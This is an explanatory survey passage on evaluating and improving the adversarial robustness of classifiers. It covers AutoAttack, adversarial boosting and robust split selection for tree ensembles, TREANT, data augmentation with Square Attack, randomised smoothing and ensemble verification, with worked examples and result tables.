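AutoAttack is still the usual test for image networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard has 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 photographs under an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) selects ten of them, whose accuracy under attack ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best of the ten misclassifies about three in ten images under attack, including some that it gets wrong without an attack.

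AutoAttack can reveal that a network was trained against too weak an attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* compares networks that classify photographs into 100 classes, using four perturbation budgets. Networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with added noise had 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest budget and 0.00% at the largest. Networks trained with ten-step PGD had 23.78% and 4.13% at the same budgets.

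Many researchers run a version of AutoAttack that takes less compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and tests a quarter of the images, which gives accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four attacks on 1,024 images. It also repeats Carlini and colleagues' advice to use varied attacks, check that they have converged, and adapt them to the defence. AutoAttack covers the first two, but the evaluator has to do the third. For example, if a defence rounds its input, the evaluator has to add BPDA. Otherwise three of the four attacks will fail because rounding removes the gradients they need, even if the model isn't robust.

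### Adversarial boosting

FGSM can't generate adversarial training examples for trees because it would return each training point unchanged. PGD would add only random noise. The developer needs an attack that works without a gradient, or a different way to build the trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues took the first route with adversarial boosting, again on handwritten 2s and 6s. Before adding each tree, they did the following:

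1. For each training image, they ran their fast one-feature-at-a-time attack on the trees built so far. It could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels, by any amount.
2. They added the altered images to the originals, with the correct labels.
3. They trained the next tree on both.

The model was trained on new adversarial examples in each of its 1,000 rounds, but no round used more than 24,000 images. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. The final test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than the 0.25% of ordinary boosting.

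Finding the smallest change that fools the model was also much harder for the hardened model. The MILP solver, which had found this change for the original model, had not finished after a day on a six-core computer. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore started the solver from the fast attack's result, stopped it after an hour, and reported the best change found by then.

### Better under one norm, worse under three

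The hardened model seemed more robust than any other model in the study under L0, which counts the changed pixels. But it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

The figures for the original trees are exact, while those for the hardened trees are upper bounds from an unfinished search. If the search has already found a smaller change than the original model's minimum, the hardened model is weaker. A larger upper bound under L0 is less certain evidence of improvement, because it could be partly due to smaller changes that the solver hadn't found yet.

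A small example shows how training against L0 changes can do this. Suppose an input has five features, all equal to 0.2. Model 1 predicts class A if the first feature is above 0.6. Model 2 predicts class A if at least three of the five are above 0.25.

| Smallest change to reach class A | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| L∞ | 0.40 | 0.05 |

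Model 2's decision depends on more features, so an attacker has to change more of them, but each change can be tiny because the thresholds are close to the input. An evaluator who tested only with the L0 attack used in training would choose Model 2 and miss its weakness to small changes in many features.

Networks also need to be tested under more than one norm. The ten models in *Auto-ART* are ranked under L∞, but the paper also tests them with L2 and L1 attacks, on the grounds that a single norm can hide the worst failures.

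Chen and colleagues suggest another reason why adversarial boosting gave uneven results. Each new tree is trained on attacks against the trees before it, but those earlier trees never change. The first few trees were trained on almost no adversarial examples, and they remain weak points in the final model. Adversarial training of a neural network, by contrast, keeps updating every weight.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

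Chen and colleagues' own method builds robustness into every split, starting with the first tree. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold η with the best score S. Their method picks the pair with the best score after an attacker has moved the training points:

best (j, η) = the pair that maximises [ min over allowed changes of S(j, η) ]

The attacker can move each point by up to ε in every feature. Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides, and changes to other features don't affect the split. In one illustration with ten points, the most accurate split classifies 80% of them correctly, but the attacker can push every point across the threshold, which reduces the accuracy to 0. A split on the other feature classifies 70% correctly whatever the attacker does.

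Finding the exact worst case takes too long because m movable points give 2ᵐ combinations. For boosted trees, the method tries only four: leave the points alone, move them all right, move them all left, or swap the two groups. It then uses the lowest of the four scores.

The earlier Gini example had ten payments, four of them fraudulent. A test on the amount sent the four fraudulent payments and one legitimate one to the right. Suppose two of those fraudulent payments, and three of the legitimate ones on the left, are within ε of the threshold:

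| What the attacker does | Left side | Right side | Impurity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 fraud, 5 legitimate | 4 fraud, 1 legitimate | 0.320 |
| Moves all five right | 0 fraud, 2 legitimate | 4 fraud, 4 legitimate | 0.080 |
| Moves all five left | 2 fraud, 5 legitimate | 2 fraud, 1 legitimate | 0.061 |
| Swaps the two groups | 2 fraud, 2 legitimate | 2 fraud, 4 legitimate | 0.013 |

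The robust score of this split on the amount is 0.013. Suppose a test on the account's age sends three fraudulent payments and one legitimate one to the right. Its score is only 0.163, but an attacker can't reduce it because no payment is near the threshold. Ordinary training would split on the amount, while robust training would split on the account's age.

### How much do robust splits help?

Chen and colleagues added this rule to XGBoost and measured the smallest harmful L∞ change with the exact MILP attack. Features run from 0 to 1:

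| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average smallest change, ordinary | Average smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

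On the digits task, the smallest change needed to fool the model became almost five times larger, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Adversarial boosting had made L∞ robustness worse on the same task. On cod-rna, the gain was modest and the model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy.

The size of the gain also depends on the attack that measures it. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* tested ordinary and robustly trained boosted trees on all ten digits:

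| Attack | Average L∞ change, ordinary trees | Average L∞ change, robust trees | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (labels) | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube (scores) | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| LT-Attack (structure) | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| MILP (exact) | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

An evaluator who relied on a label-only attack would greatly underestimate the benefit of robust training. Sign-OPT overestimates the ordinary model's robustness by a factor of 14, but the robust model's by a factor of less than 2. A likely explanation is that ordinary trees have many small pockets of the wrong class close to the input, which a weak attack misses, and that robust splits remove most of them. The exact ratio is uncertain because the MILP average covers only 50 images for the ordinary trees and at least 500 for the robust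 ones.

Robust training also changed which attacks were worth running. The exact MILP attack's time per image rose from 6.25 to 20 minutes on the digits, and from 15 to 74 minutes on images of clothing. LT-Attack still took about 0.24 seconds per digit, and its average change fell from 107% above the optimum to 7%. On the robust digit model, the MILP therefore takes thousands of times longer to find a change that is, on average, only slightly smaller. Under L2, however, LT-Attack's changes were still 39% above the optimum.

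These patterns don't hold on ijcnn1, where the solver became faster and the exact average fell from 0.031 for the ordinary trees to 0.022 for the robust ones, although Chen and colleagues had found a small rise. The two averages come from different samples of test inputs, so it isn't clear whether robust training helped on this dataset.

### TREANT

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, object that the four cases can miss the worst one. The fraud example confirms this. If the attacker moves both fraudulent payments left but only two of the three legitimate ones right, each side has two fraudulent and three legitimate payments. The split then removes no impurity, whereas the four cases gave a reduction of 0.013.

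Their second objection is that a split may look safe when the algorithm chooses it and become unsafe as the tree grows. They show this with seven training examples whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The tree predicts a number, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. The first split separates the three examples with the lowest targets from the rest, but an attacker can push the example with target 0 across the threshold.

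- An ordinary tree predicts −1 on the left and 2 on the right. Its loss is 2 without an attack and 5 with one.
- TREANT assumes the attack when it chooses the predictions, and gets −1.5 and 1.6. The loss under attack falls to 3.7.
- Splitting the right side again, on a feature the attacker can't change, gives predictions of 1 and 2 there. The attacker now does better by leaving the example on the left, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1. The loss under attack rises to 3.75, so the extra split has made the tree worse.
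- TREANT adds a constraint that the attacker must have no reason to change plans. The prediction of 1 becomes 1.5, and the loss under attack falls to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues also replace the norm with a list of permitted changes, each of which uses part of the attacker's budget. On data about credit-card defaults, for instance, the attacker can reduce a payment delay by one month for 10 units of budget. Such a list can restrict a field to changes in one direction, which an L∞ budget can't do.

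They trained and attacked each model with the same budget. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust splits | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |
| Census income, 60 | 0.827 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
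| Census income, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |

TREANT's advantage grows with the attacker's budget. Robust splits did worse than adversarial boosting in 12 of the 14 comparisons, the reverse of what the digit results would suggest. But the attacker in these comparisons followed cost rules, and Calzavara and colleagues used a stronger attack in adversarial boosting than the original method did. TREANT also started with an advantage because its trees formed a random forest, and ordinary forests generally resisted attacks better than ordinary boosted trees in the same tests.

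Researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to train such models, the subject of *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

### Retraining on Square Attack examples

A developer can also leave the training algorithm alone and change only the data. Rajhans and Khawarev ran Square Attack on training examples with ε = 0.3, added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set, and trained each model again. They measured the robustness index under Square Attack before and after:

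| Dataset | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost improved most on the phishing data, where its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. On the UNSW-NB15 network traffic, its index rose by just 0.075. The forest gained more there, but its accuracy at the full budget was still only 7%.

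Rajhans and Khawarev think the phishing forest got worse because ε = 0.3 was too large for a model that was already fairly robust. Chance could also explain much of the 0.049 drop. The index comes from 300 inputs, and the same forest scored 0.793 in their main experiment, so the "before" figure alone varies by half the size of the drop.

The large gain for XGBoost needs a harder test, because the same attack was used to generate the training examples and to measure the final score. Square Attack, in its original form, tries only the ends of each feature's permitted range. Suppose a tree switches to the wrong class above 0.5, and the input is 0.3 with ε = 0.25. The attack finds 0.55, and retraining may add a second threshold at 0.52 that restores the correct class above it. Square Attack now fails at both ends of the range, 0.05 and 0.55, but the tree still gives the wrong class at 0.51.

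The other attacks give mixed evidence. For XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, the index also rose by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, suggesting that some of the improvement is general. On the phishing data, ZOO did slightly more damage than before, lowering the index from 0.977 to 0.928. LT-Attack could check the retrained trees for gaps like the one at 0.51, since it reads every threshold.

### Certified models

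Training against an attack makes that attack fail more often, but doesn't prove that other attacks will fail. A certificate proves that no attack can succeed on a particular input within a given radius, measured in a given norm. An L∞ certificate of 0.1 also rules out every L1 or L2 change of size 0.1, because such a change can't move any feature by more than 0.1. It doesn't rule out an L0 attack that moves one feature by 0.4. To succeed, an attacker has to go beyond the radius or choose an input without a certificate.

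Randomised smoothing, which Rajhans and Khawarev mention among the defences for networks, can certify any classifier, including trees. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each, and returns the most common label. With two classes and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winning label's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On the three trees with σ = 0.1, about 99.6% of noisy copies of (0.3, 0.3) are class B, so R is 0.27. A change of 0.224 fools the original trees, but the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, which still gives class B there. Because the share comes from a random sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

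Smoothing also makes the trees' vote share change gradually with the input, because it averages over random points as NES does. An attacker who goes beyond the certified radius can therefore estimate a gradient of the vote share.

### Verifying a tree ensemble

Verification can provide such proofs for the trees themselves, without noise. Chen and colleagues showed that verifying a single tree exactly takes only linear time. For ensembles, they compute a lower bound on the smallest harmful change.

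The verifier builds a graph with one point for each leaf that an input within ε can reach. It connects two leaves from different trees if a single input can reach both. A set of leaves, one from each tree and all connected to each other, gives an output that the ensemble can produce. The verifier must find the highest total among these sets. If that total is on the correct side of zero, no adversarial example exists within ε.

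Andriushchenko and Hein add up the best leaf of each tree, which gives a quick limit on the total, but this limit can be too high. In the earlier example of two trees that test the same threshold, the limit was +2 although the real sum is always −1. Chen and colleagues fix this by merging trees. The merged tree gives −1 on both sides of the threshold, so the limit drops to −1, which shows that the input is safe.

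A large ensemble has too many trees to merge all at once, so the verifier merges them in small groups and adds up the best output of each group. Larger groups give a tighter limit but take longer. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes a ten-step binary search over ε that turns these results into a lower bound on the smallest change. It also criticises the merging because most of the work goes into steps that don't improve the limit.

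The evaluator can then distinguish safe inputs from those on which the attack merely failed. Suppose LT-Attack fools a hardened model on 30 of 100 correctly classified inputs at ε = 0.1, and the verifier proves 55 others safe. The model's accuracy on these 100 inputs under the best possible attack is then between 55% and 70%. For the remaining 15 inputs, a better attack might lower the upper bound, and a better verifier might raise the lower bound.
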